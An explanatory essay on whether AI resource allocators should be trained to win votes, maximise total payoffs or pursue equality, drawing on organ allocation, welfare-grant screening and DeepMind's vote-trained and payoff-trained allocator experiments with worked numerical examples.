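# Votes, payoffs or equality: what should an AI that divides resources aim at?

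## What can an AI resource allocator aim at?

An AI resource allocator is a computer system that decides how much of a scarce good each person in a group receives. The good may be money, food, a donated organ or a share of a fish stock. The system may be a scoring formula with a few dozen inputs, a neural network or a general-purpose language model. Economists have long studied the same role, which they call the "social planner". *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a social planner as an individual or institution "that decides who gets what". Some allocators already make important decisions. The British health service matches donated livers to patients by algorithm, and South Africa has vetted millions of grant applicants automatically.

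Every allocator needs a standard for judging whether one division is better than another. In machine learning that standard is the objective, a single number, computed from what happens, that training tries to maximise. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI systems that design economic rules and mentions three things such a system might maximise: equality among the participants, their total return, or their votes. These aims often conflict, and people argued over them long before anyone could train a network on them.

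### Why the objective is a moral choice

An optimiser finds the best allocation for a given objective, so someone has to decide beforehand whether that objective is worth optimising. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) places the system's goals among the planner's first decisions, along with the size of the benefit, the information available for targeting and the number of people the programme can serve.

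The liver scheme shows how much can hang on a detail. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, describes the aim in its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page as placing each organ with the patient most likely to benefit from it. The algorithm predicts each patient's survival with the transplant and without it, then ranks patients by the difference. But it looks only five years ahead. The developers had data for that period and not for longer ones, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

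Suppose a 30-year-old would live four years without a new liver and forty with it, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and twelve with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 36 years and the older one 11. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains one year and the older one four, so the older patient goes first. This advantage for older patients seems to be unintended. NHS Blood and Transplant disputes the strongest version of the complaint, citing 133 people aged 17 to 39 who received livers through the score over three financial years. It has since completed a review of the scheme, which its *Medical Director Bulletin* describes as moving to implementation.

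A way of dividing resources implies an objective even if nobody writes one down. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) inferred such an objective from PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that ranked households for support. They modelled the programme's value as a weighted sum of households' benefits, estimated how much different households gained, and asked which weights would reproduce the ranking. Indigenous households ranked higher than others, but they also gained so much more from the programme that the ranking fitted a weight 11.7% lower than that of non-indigenous households.

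These weights are implied and may not match what officials intended. They also depend on which outcomes the analyst includes. In the same data, a planner who cared only about schooling would have put richer households first, and one who cared only about health would have put indigenous households first.

### Three targets, and what they measure

The vote target is to choose whichever allocation, or rule for making allocations, the participants vote for. The payoff target is to maximise the sum of participants' payoffs, meaning the money or goods they actually end up with. A distributive target is to satisfy some principle about how shares compare or how low any share may fall, such as equal shares or enough for everyone. Google DeepMind researchers have trained one allocator to win votes and another to raise total payoffs.

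A payoff differs from welfare, which is how well a person's life goes. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) separates the two formally. It starts with a measurable outcome, such as an allocation or a level of service, and uses a function for each person to convert that outcome into a judgement of how well that person fares. The designer ranks outcomes for society as a whole only after this conversion. Targeting payoffs skips the conversion. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, for instance, train their allocator on the money that players take home and describe this as achieving high social welfare. Skipping this step probably does little harm in a game for small sums among strangers.

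Where needs differ, equal incomes can leave people unequally well off, as when one person has to spend half their income on care that another doesn't need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* concludes that income inequality is not always bad, since it may compensate for unequal needs. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) makes a related point about livers, asking that decisions about who receives one consider quality of life as well as survival.

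Sometimes the measure doesn't even capture the payoff. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes how South Africa checked applicants for a grant of 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month. One test treated any bank deposit as income, so a loan or money received on someone else's behalf could count against an applicant. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. It is unclear how much of that fall the deposit test caused, because the test was part of a wider change that also moved all applications online. In January 2025 the High Court declared the regulations behind the automated bank and database checks invalid, and the government appealed.

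### Five people, four policies

The targets favor different policies in the small example below. Five people face four possible policies, with the payoffs shown. We assume for now that the payoffs are certain, that a unit is worth the same to everyone, and that people vote for whichever policy gives them the most.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total | Lowest | Gini |
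|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 31 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| W | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 24 | 3 | 0.30 |

An allocator that aims to win a majority vote picks X. Persons 1, 2 and 3 do better under X than under any other policy, so X beats each of the others by three votes to two. An allocator that aims for the largest total payoff picks Y, which has a total of 31. One that aims for equality picks Z. One that aims for the largest total among policies that leave everyone with at least 3 picks W.

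Hardly anyone objects to a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. But none of the four policies is a Pareto improvement on any other. Even the move from X to Y, which adds 11 units overall, takes one unit each from persons 1, 2 and 3. Most changes in public policy likewise hurt some group, so the Pareto principle usually can't narrow the options.

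The last column of the table is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. (With five people the maximum is 0.8.) It is the sum of the payoff gaps between all pairs of people, counting each pair twice, divided by 2 × the number of people squared × the average payoff. Under X, six pairs differ by 5, so the gaps add up to 2 × 6 × 5 = 60. The divisor is 2 × 25 × 4 = 200, and 60/200 is 0.30. The same calculation gives 96/310 for Y and 72/240 for W.

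So X, Y and W have about the same Gini coefficient, although the worst-off person has 1 under X, 2 under Y and 3 under W. Someone who worries about inequality because of how it affects the worst-off would learn very little from the Gini column.

A designer who cares about more than one of these aims can combine them in a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's payoffs or welfare into one score for ranking allocations. Economists write it as W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x is the state of affairs, Uᵢ(x) is how well person i does in it, and W is the formula that combines them (not policy W). One such function adds up the payoffs and ranks Y first, while another takes the lowest payoff and ranks Z first.

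*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as allocators of work, using a score that multiplies a measure of efficiency by one minus the Gini coefficient. If efficiency is measured by total payoff, this kind of score is 14 for X, 21.4 for Y, 20 for Z and 16.8 for W. Y wins again, but narrowly, and choosing to multiply the two terms is itself a decision about how much equality is worth. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) says that the parameters of such functions "encode normative judgments" and that the people affected should have a say in them.

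Majority voting uses less information than either of those formulas, because it uses only each person's ranking of the options. If person 4's payoff under Y rose from 14 to 1,400, no votes would change.

Policy W won in a different way, through a constraint. A target is something to maximize, whereas a constraint is a condition that an allocation either meets or fails. Here the target was total payoff and the constraint was a floor of 3. Y meets a floor of 2 or lower and wins, but W wins if the floor is 3, and only Z meets a floor of 4. Calling the floor a side condition therefore understates its effect. Constraints are still useful, particularly for repairing a target that is hard to replace. Narayanan and colleagues suggest one for the liver scheme that would keep the age distribution of recipients roughly in line with what society thinks right.

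### When the division changes the total

Each policy in the table is a finished allocation, a list of who gets what. Real allocators mostly apply an allocation rule, a procedure that produces such a list from people's circumstances and behaviour. For example, the American kidney allocation system ranks patients anew for each donated kidney, using factors such as waiting time, distance and how well donor and patient match (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026, *Organ Allocation and Transplantation*).

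People can respond to an allocation rule in ways that change how much there is to divide. Singapore and Israel, for example, have transplant rules that give people a reason to donate organs. Singapore gives priority for transplants to people who have not opted out of donating. Israel gives some priority to registered donors and to families who consented to a relative's donation.

The best-known danger is free riding, in which someone benefits from what others contribute but contributes little or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the problem as implicit in Thomas Hobbes's account of the state and explicit in the work of David Hume. Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

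*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which an allocator divides a common fund among players. In the simplest version, four players each start a round with 10 coins and choose how many to contribute. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the allocator then pays it back to the players. Under an equal split, if everyone contributes everything, the fund grows from 40 coins to 64 and each player ends the round with 16. If one player keeps all 10 coins, the fund grows from 30 to 48 and pays 12 to each, so the free rider finishes with 22 and the others with 12. Each contributed coin returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it, whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing. If all four do this, they end with 10 each instead of 16. The real players didn't stop contributing immediately, but under equal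 division their contributions declined over the ten rounds.

If each player instead gets back 1.6 times what they put in, contributing everything becomes the best move, and four full contributors again finish with 16 each. Both rules can produce this equal allocation, but only the proportional one gives a selfish player a reason to contribute.

The drawback of the proportional rule is that it preserves inequality when players start with different amounts. If one player has 10 coins and the other three have 2 each, and all of them contribute everything, the rich player gets 16 and each of the others gets 3.2, so the rich player still has five times as much as anyone else. An equal split of the same fund would give everyone 6.4, which is less than the 10 coins the rich player started with and gives them a strong reason not to contribute.

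This makes each row of the five-person table a forecast about behaviour, and the forecast may be wrong. Suppose policy Z pools everything, the more productive members cut back, and each person gets 3 instead of the expected 4. Z is still equal, so an allocator that aims only at equality would still choose it. But W, at (3,3,3,3,12), would now be a Pareto improvement on Z, because person 5 would gain 9 units and nobody would lose any.

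## What does an AI learn when trained to win votes?

The best-known allocator trained to win votes came from Google DeepMind's "Democratic AI" project. In 2022 Koster and colleagues trained a neural network to divide a common fund among four players, with votes as its only reward. They then ran elections in which about 3,500 people chose between the network's rule and a rival. The network's rule beat all three standard rules it faced, but its lead over the strongest was small, and most of that lead came from games in which every player started with the same amount.

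### The game and its three standard rules

Koster and colleagues used the common-fund game from the previous section, in which contributions grow by a factor of 1.6, but let the players start with different amounts. One participant, chosen at random, is the "head" player and receives 10 coins in every round. The three "tail" players all receive the same amount as one another, which can be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each. After ten rounds the group starts again under a different rule.

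The researchers tested the network against three rules that represent familiar political positions. The first two are the equal split and the proportional rule from the previous section. In the formulas below, yᵢ is the payout to player i, cᵢ is that player's contribution, eᵢ is the player's endowment (the coins received at the start of the round), and C is the sum of the four contributions.

- Strict egalitarian: yᵢ = 1.6 × C / 4.
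- Libertarian: yᵢ = 1.6 × cᵢ.
- Liberal egalitarian: yᵢ = 1.6 × C × (cᵢ/eᵢ) / P, where P is the sum of the four players' ratios of contribution to endowment. Someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, and with the tail players contributing everything, the rules give these payouts per round:

| Rule | Head gives 10: payout to head | Head gives 10: payout to each tail | Head gives 5: payout to head | Head gives 5: payout to each tail |
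|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 3.2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

A head player who gives 5 coins and keeps 5 ends the round with 9.4 coins under the strict egalitarian rule, 13 under the libertarian rule and 7.5 under the liberal egalitarian rule. Compared with giving everything, this leaves the head player 3 coins better off under the strict egalitarian rule, about 1 better off under the liberal egalitarian rule and 3 worse off under the libertarian rule.

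So the liberal egalitarian rule penalizes a rich player for holding back, but not always enough to make contributing worthwhile. If all four players contribute everything, each gets 0.4 × (10 + 3t) coins, where t is a tail player's endowment. A head player who contributes nothing keeps 10 coins, so contributing everything is better for them only when t is above 5. Tail players don't have this temptation. A tail player with 2 coins who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends the round with 2 coins instead of 6.4.

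In an experiment with 756 people, behaviour roughly followed these incentives. Contributions fell under equal division, while the head player's contributions rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat. Head players also gave less under that rule when the others were poorer.

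### Training on simulated voters

Training by trial and error takes millions of games, far more than people could play, so the researchers built an artificial electorate of neural networks, trained on several thousand games from pilot studies to imitate how people play. Each network took in all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts, kept a memory of earlier rounds, and produced a probability for each number of coins a person might contribute next.

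The allocator was a separate network. In each round it received the players' current endowments and contributions and produced four shares that added up to the whole fund. It had no memory, so it couldn't punish players for earlier choices, and it treated all four seats alike. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system step by step to raise a reward, in this case the expected number of votes for the allocator. At each of 10,000 steps they simulated 512 games under the allocator's current rule and 512 under a rival rule, paired the games, and had the simulated players vote between the two in each pair.

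To find a strong rival, Koster and colleagues defined a family of rules with two parameters. One sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution rather than the others'. The other sets whether contributions are measured in coins or as fractions of endowment. All three standard rules belong to this family. The liberal egalitarian rule won a tournament in which the simulated voters chose between rules, so the network trained against it.

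New groups of people then tried the trained rule. Each group played ten rounds with an equal split, then ten under the network's rule and ten under a rival rule. The order of the last two varied, and players weren't told how either worked. They then voted for which of the two they wanted to play again for money. A rule's chance of being used in that last game equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The researchers added the new games to their data and repeated the cycle.

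The allocator was rewarded for each vote it won rather than for winning a majority. In a group with one rich player and three poorer ones, the three poorer players' votes are enough for a majority, but an allocator that gives up the rich player's vote loses a quarter of the possible reward.

### The payoff target inside the votes

The simulated players voted by a formula. For each of the two games, take a player's payout in every round, divide it by the player's endowment, and add up the ten results. Call the totals R_A and R_B. The probability of a vote for rule A was

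1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B))).

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. One extra coin from rule A in a single round raises R_A by 0.5 and the probability to 67% for a player with an endowment of 2, but raises R_A by only 0.1 and the probability to 53% for a player with an endowment of 10. In training, the vote target therefore amounted to a payoff target that gave a poor player's coin up to five times the weight of a rich player's.

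The voting formula differs from a plain weighted sum in two ways. The curve flattens as a player becomes nearly certain to vote for the allocator. One extra coin in each of the ten rounds raises the 2-coin player's probability of doing so to 99.9%, after which more coins gain the allocator almost nothing. The formula also leaves out the coins that players keep. Under the liberal egalitarian rule in the table, a head player who gives everything receives a payout of 6.4 and ends with 6.4 coins, while one who gives nothing receives no payout and ends with 10. Under the formula, the head player would tend to vote for the game with the 6.4 payout, even though it leaves them with fewer coins.

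Training on votes relieves AI researchers of only part of the burden of choosing an objective, which is less than Koster and colleagues argue. They based the reward formula on how people voted in pilot games, where payout relative to endowment was the best predictor of votes. But a planner who believed on moral grounds that coins should count for more when they go to poorer players could have written much the same formula.

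The formula fits votes in the later elections less well. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the study, predicts votes from relative payout, absolute payout in coins and the group's total contributions. Relative payout helped to predict votes in the elections against every rival. But the evidence for an effect of absolute payout was stronger in the elections against the libertarian rule (t-statistics of 3.72 for absolute payout and 2.45 for relative) and the liberal egalitarian rule (5.31 and 4.15). If both kinds of payout matter, a coin still sways a poor voter more than a rich one, but less than five times as much.

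### The learned rule and its results

The network learned a version of the liberal egalitarian rule with a harsh penalty added. It paid players roughly according to the fraction of their endowment that they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The poorer players therefore gained from the head player's wealth, and free riders lost out whether they were rich or poor.

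This rule won 513 of 776 votes (66%) against the strict egalitarian rule, 450 of 740 (60.8%) against the libertarian one and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against the liberal egalitarian one. The table shows the network's percentage of the vote by endowment, as reported in the preprint. The last column concerns a second AI allocator, which Koster and colleagues trained without data on how people contribute.

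| Endowments | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | Second AI allocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8 | 62.2 | 43.5 | 55.4 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 66.7 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 51.1 | 64.5 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 48.0 |

When endowments are equal, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian formulas give identical payouts, so the bottom row contains the same contest twice, and the network won it both times. Tacchetti and colleagues report that in these games it paid generous contributors more than their proportional share, and suggest that this helped players learn sooner that contributing pays. In the other four rows combined, the network took 711 of 1,396 votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, or 50.9%, which is practically a tie. (The votes in the liberal egalitarian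 column add up to 1,768, not the published 1,744. The corrected total would put the network's overall share at 53.8%.)

At the greatest inequality, the network won only 43.5% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the published paper, the researchers pool these games with those where the endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4, which gives the network 47.4%, and report no reliable difference between the two rules. But they used a one-sided test of whether the network did better, which can't detect that it did worse. The simulated elections didn't predict the loss, because the network won between 51.0% and 51.9% of the vote in them at every endowment, whereas its share among real voters ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%.

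The second allocator shows why the researchers imitated people. They trained it with the same voting formula, but on simulated players that simply adjust their contributions to earn more. With unequal endowments, it learned to pay mainly the tail players and neglect the head player. Real head players soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and everyone suffered, including the tail players. The fund depended on the head player, who held 10 of the group's 16 coins in the most unequal games. Overall, the original network won 421 of 736 votes (57.2%) against the second allocator, though the two received about equal shares of the vote when endowments were 10, 4, 4, 4 or fully equal.

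Koster and colleagues also recruited 61 former players to act as allocators, trained them for up to an hour on simulated groups, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. These human referees divided the fund in games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and 62.4% of the players preferred the network to the referees. The referees were more reluctant than the network to give the head player a low payout, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing a large share of their small endowments.

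The network's win over the referees is limited evidence that machines judge better than people, because the referees had practised on three full games and the network on millions. At the same endowments, a simple human formula, the liberal egalitarian rule, won 48.2% of the votes against the network, compared with 37.6% for the referees. People seem to have been better at writing a rule for popular divisions than at improvising them round by round.

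### What moved the voters

After voting, players answered seven questions about the two allocators, such as which was fairer and which would make everyone better off. Koster and colleagues found that every answer except the one about leniency helped to predict the vote. The strongest predictor by far was which allocator players said would make them do better individually, and the researchers concluded that voting was mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested. Because the players had already voted, some of the other reasons may be justifications after the fact.

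The payout data support this, since adding the Gini coefficient or the other players' payouts made the statistical model of voting fit less well. The rule also paid most voters well by keeping the fund large, so its popularity is weak evidence that people wanted equality for its own sake.

People also vote to reward contributors when no AI is involved. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026), 76 groups of five played a 25-round game. Each player received 10 units per round and could contribute to a common fund, which was then doubled. In some groups, players voted every round on whether to divide the fund among those who had given at least the group average, those who had given no more than the average, or everyone equally. When voting was free, most players usually voted to reward the higher contributors. Contributions in these groups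 rose over time and averaged 6.99 units, compared with 3.88 in groups that always split the fund equally.

This supports the penalty for free riders in the network's rule. It doesn't show how to treat unequal starting positions, because all the players had the same endowment. The experiment also points to a weakness of votes as a signal. When each vote cost 3 units, players abstained 40% of the time, compared with 2.4% when voting was free, and average contributions were only 5.12. An allocator trained on such votes would learn mostly from the people who still voted.

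### What a win over chosen rivals proves

An election between two rules shows only which of the two people prefer. Koster and colleagues drew their standard rivals from the two-dial family and used simulated voters to find the toughest, so a rule outside that family might still beat the network's. Majority preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, although the researchers found no such circle in their simulated tournament. They describe choosing the rivals as one way people stay in control of the process, but that choice can also mislead, because almost any rule will look popular beside a bad enough one.

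The setting may also have favoured the network's rule. Chance set the endowments, so no head player had earned the extra coins, and voters might be less keen to redistribute money that someone had worked for. Players learned each rule by playing under it, and might have voted differently after reading a description. They also didn't know whether a person or a machine was dividing the fund. Koster and colleagues thought that players might have favoured human referees had they known. The University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots research reveals people prefer AI to make decisions* offers some evidence the other way. It describes an experiment in which over 200 people in the UK and Germany voted on whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute earnings between two people.

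In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name "Democratic AI". They call the method "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning" and argue that democracy also needs leadership, organised groups and deliberation. The dispute is partly about the word "democratic". Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, have since accepted that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy".

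Deliberation does matter for the vote target, however, because people may change their minds when they deliberate, as Sætra and colleagues point out. A method that adds up existing preferences does not account for this. The DeepMind votes recorded what people wanted after ten rounds under each rule. The players never got to argue during the game about which rule was fairer, and if they had, they might have voted differently.

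### Starting from a random rule

A follow-up, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), removed the rival rule and the voting formula that the researchers had supplied by hand. The researchers began with an allocator that followed a random rule. Groups of people played two games in a row under this rule and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only in how the players happened to behave, but the votes still carried information about what kind of game people like. The researchers fitted a model that predicted votes from every player's endowment, contribution and payout in every round. They then improved the allocator in simulated elections against copies of itself, tested the new version with new people, and repeated the process.

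After seven cycles with 1,656 participants, further training brought little improvement. In a final test, the rule won 54.3% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p < 0.06). It closely resembled the rule from Democratic AI, but its training used only 1,242 games of human data, compared with 4,809 in the earlier project. The penalty for free riding grew during training. In games with tail endowments of 8, when the head player gave nothing and each tail player gave 2 coins, the head player received about 17% of the fund at the fourth cycle and 6.1% at the seventh.

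This allocator had no built-in rule for dividing payouts by endowments, so the similarity suggests that the first network's rule wasn't just a product of its voting formula. The evidence is weaker because the two projects shared a team and a game and used similar network designs.

The method requires real people to live under unfinished rules, beginning with a random one. That is tolerable in a game for small sums. For real policies, Balaguer and colleagues suggest restricting the allocator beforehand so that it can't try out harmful policies. They also found that people changed their behaviour as the rule changed, so models fitted to early cycles predicted later cycles less and less well. A vote-trained allocator would therefore need fresh votes for as long as its rule kept changing. Participants who knew this might behave strategically to sway the next version, a risk that Tacchetti and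 colleagues say current methods do not rule out.

The later paper *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates societies in which language models play workers who pay taxes and elect one of themselves each year to set the tax rates. A candidate needs a majority to win and gains nothing from further votes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than the other two. In a society of 100, the leader changed almost every year, and total welfare jumped when a good tax schedule was introduced and drifted when a poor one was. No people voted in either simulation, so the results are evidence of what a winner-takes-all vote can produce, but not of what people would choose.

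## What does an AI learn when trained to raise total payoffs?

The vote-trained allocator divided a fund that players built from scratch each round, so one bad round did no lasting damage. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster and colleagues set a harder problem, in which a group that kept too much had less to share in the next round. They trained a neural network to maximise the total money that players kept. The network earned people more than equal or proportional shares did, and spread the money more evenly than proportional shares did. But players gave better ratings to a simple formula that earned them less.

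### A pool that players must refill

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 coins and can never hold more. In each round, the allocator offers every player some of the pool. The players keep part of their offers as payoff and return the rest, which grows by 40% as it goes back into the pool. Coins that the allocator holds back don't grow. The game lasts 40 rounds unless the pool runs out first. The players didn't know the number of rounds.

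Suppose the allocator offers the whole pool, R, and the players return a fraction f of it. The next pool is 1.4 × f × R, up to a maximum of 200 coins. To keep the pool from shrinking, the players have to return at least 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71.4%. From a full pool of 200, they can return 142.9 coins, which grow back to 200, and keep the other 57.1. Over 40 rounds they keep about 2,286 coins, compared with 200 if they keep everything in the first round and leave the pool empty.

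As in the vote-trained allocator's game, an equal split encourages free riding because each coin a player returns brings them only 0.35 coins in the next round.

### Equal, mixed and proportional shares

The researchers compared the AI with three simple rules from one family. After an equal first round, player i receives

eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C,

where cᵢ is what the player returned in the previous round, C is what all four returned, and w is a mixing weight. The rule is equal when w = 1, proportional when w = 0 and mixed when w = 0.5.

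Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) illustrate the game in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the study, with a round in which each player receives 50 coins and the four return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned coins grow to 58.8. The three rules would then make these offers:

| Rule | Player who returned 14 | Each player who returned 0 | Player who returned 28 |
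|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Mixed | 17.2 | 7.4 | 27.0 |
| Proportional | 19.6 | 0 | 39.2 |

Until the pool is full, the proportional rule pays each player exactly 1.4 times what they returned, which in effect splits the common pool into four private accounts. A player who returns nothing even once is permanently excluded, because they get no further offers and so have nothing to return.

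In Experiment 1, 640 people played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each of the three rules and 40 under the AI. The table shows how many games still had active players in round 40 and the approximate Gini coefficient of the players' total payoffs. The Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.75 in a group of four.

| Allocator | At least one player active | All four active | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
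| Equal | 5% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Equal shares usually made the pool collapse quickly and produced the lowest total payoff. They had a low Gini coefficient, but mostly because all four players ended up with little. Proportional shares sustained more pools, but always by losing players along the way.

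(The AI's 36% follows from the published statement that all four players were active in 55% of its surviving games. But 26 of its 40 games survived, and no whole number of games is 55% of 26. If the 55% refers to all 40 games, it is exactly 22 of them.)

### Training on the money players keep

Koster and colleagues again trained the allocator on simulated players, this time based on 537 earlier games. The allocator's inputs were the previous offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool. It produced five shares, one for each player and one to leave in the pool.

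Its reward was the total number of coins that all the simulated players kept over the 40 rounds. The reward contained no term for equality, the number of active players or the survival of the pool.

The simulated players did not keep learning while the allocator trained, which made training easier. *The AI Economist*, a project on tax planners rewarded for both output and equality, describes learning as highly unstable when the planner and simulated people adapt to each other. But players that have stopped learning can't discover new ways to exploit a rule, so the test with real people was very important.

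The AI passed that test. Koster and colleagues put its total payoff at about 150% above that of the proportional rule, the best of the three simple ones. The simulated players had also predicted payoffs, inequality and the number of active players fairly accurately under each allocator. But the AI's pool ran out in 35% of games, and it didn't reliably last longer than the pool under the proportional rule.

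### Brief exclusions and generous returns

The AI often withheld offers from players who had kept everything, but typically for only one to five rounds. It then let them back in with a fairly generous offer. Koster and colleagues compare this to successful strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game of cooperation and betrayal. Those strategies punish a betrayal but soon go back to cooperating.

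They also suggest that the AI used generous offers to coax people into returning more. Their evidence is that its offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what those players had returned before. This is fairly weak evidence, because a player who receives more coins can return more, whatever their attitude to the allocator.

The evidence on pool size is better. The AI's offers were more equal when the pool was fuller, and the researchers tested the cause directly by giving the AI false pool sizes in simulated games. Its offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule when they understated the pool by 90%, and more equal when they overstated it.

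Memory of the whole game seems to have mattered less. A version of the allocator without it performed similarly, though slightly worse.

Excluding someone for a few rounds is a mild penalty in a game where a coin is worth 0.8 pence and nobody needs the coins for food or rent. An AI that allocated food or income and learned to exclude people in the same way could do serious harm while the total payoff stayed high.

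### Why the payoffs came out fairly equal

If total payoff is the only goal, there is no reason to keep four players in the game. One player who receives all 200 coins and returns 143 produces the same total payoff, 57 coins per round, as four players who share the pool. Koster and colleagues quote the economists Dasgupta and Heal, who wrote that "the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend".

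The equality comes from how people behave. In simulated games, players alone with the pool tended to return more than 71.4%. The pool can't hold more than 200 coins, so some of the growth was lost. A lone player who returns 160 coins, for example, produces 224, of which 24 are lost. If the allocator readmits other players at that point, they can keep coins that would otherwise be lost, and the total payoff rises. Under the AI, simulated groups with all four players active returned close to the ideal fraction most of the time.

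When the pool is low, the same target favours unequal offers. None of the growth is wasted then, and every coin a free rider keeps misses out on 40% growth. So the AI can raise total payoffs by concentrating offers on the players who return the most until the pool recovers.

The human games fit this account. Among the AI's games that lasted all 40 rounds, groups with higher total payoffs were more equal (the correlation between payoff and Gini coefficient was −0.5), but among its games that ended early, they were less equal (0.81). Under the proportional rule, groups with higher payoffs were less equal in both kinds of game.

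Equality was therefore a limited by-product of the game's conditions. In further simulations, Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to the AI's reward. As they raised the penalty, payoffs became more equal but the total fell. Training an allocator only to raise the total does not reward that trade. They also varied the pool's growth rate and maximum size. Raising either made payoffs under the AI higher and more equal, while lowering either made all the allocators do worse.

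### A simpler rule that players preferred

A neural network's policy is hard to explain to the people it affects, so Koster and colleagues looked for a formula that would behave similarly. They kept the family of rules above but let the mixing weight depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)ᵏ.

They tried a wide range of exponents on simulated players and chose the one with the highest total payoff, which was k = 22. So high an exponent makes the rule almost proportional unless the pool is nearly full:

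| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 coins |
| 190 | 0.95²² ≈ 0.32 | 15.4 coins |
| 150 | 0.75²² ≈ 0.0018 | 0.07 coins |

The last row shows what happens after a single defection. If one player keeps all 50 coins from a full pool and the other three return 71.4% of theirs, the pool falls to exactly 150 and the defector is then offered almost nothing. Players could return only whole coins, so anyone offered less than 1 coin could not contribute. Under this formula, the offer to someone who returned nothing reaches 1 coin only when the pool is above about 169. The other three therefore have to return more than 71.4% for a while before the defector can take part again. Lower exponents readmitted people sooner, but with offers too small for them to participate properly.

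In Experiment 2, which had 40 groups per allocator, players earned more under either the simple rule or the AI than under the proportional rule. Total earnings did not differ reliably between the simple rule and the AI, but the simple rule produced more equal payoffs than the AI or the proportional rule.

The researchers then trained new simulated players on 990 games, including games under the first AI and the simple rule, and used these players to train a new AI. In Experiment 3, with 80 groups per allocator, the new AI earned players more than the simple rule did (z = 2.35, p < 0.05), while the simple rule again produced more equal outcomes (z = 5.64, p < 0.001). The AI's advantage in earnings was modest, and smaller than its disadvantage in equality. These statistics imply that if we compared a random group from each allocator, the AI's group would have the higher total about 61% of the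 time, and the simple rule's group would be more equal about 76% of the time.

After the game, players rated their allocator on eight statements, using a five-point scale. Although the AI produced the highest total payoff, players judged the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions, and they were keener to play under it again.

Both allocators were designed to raise total payoffs, since the researchers chose the formula's exponent of 22 for the money it earned. The formula was more equal because a rule with one adjustable number couldn't raise the total as effectively as a neural network could. The result therefore doesn't show that people rejected the payoff target in favour of equality.

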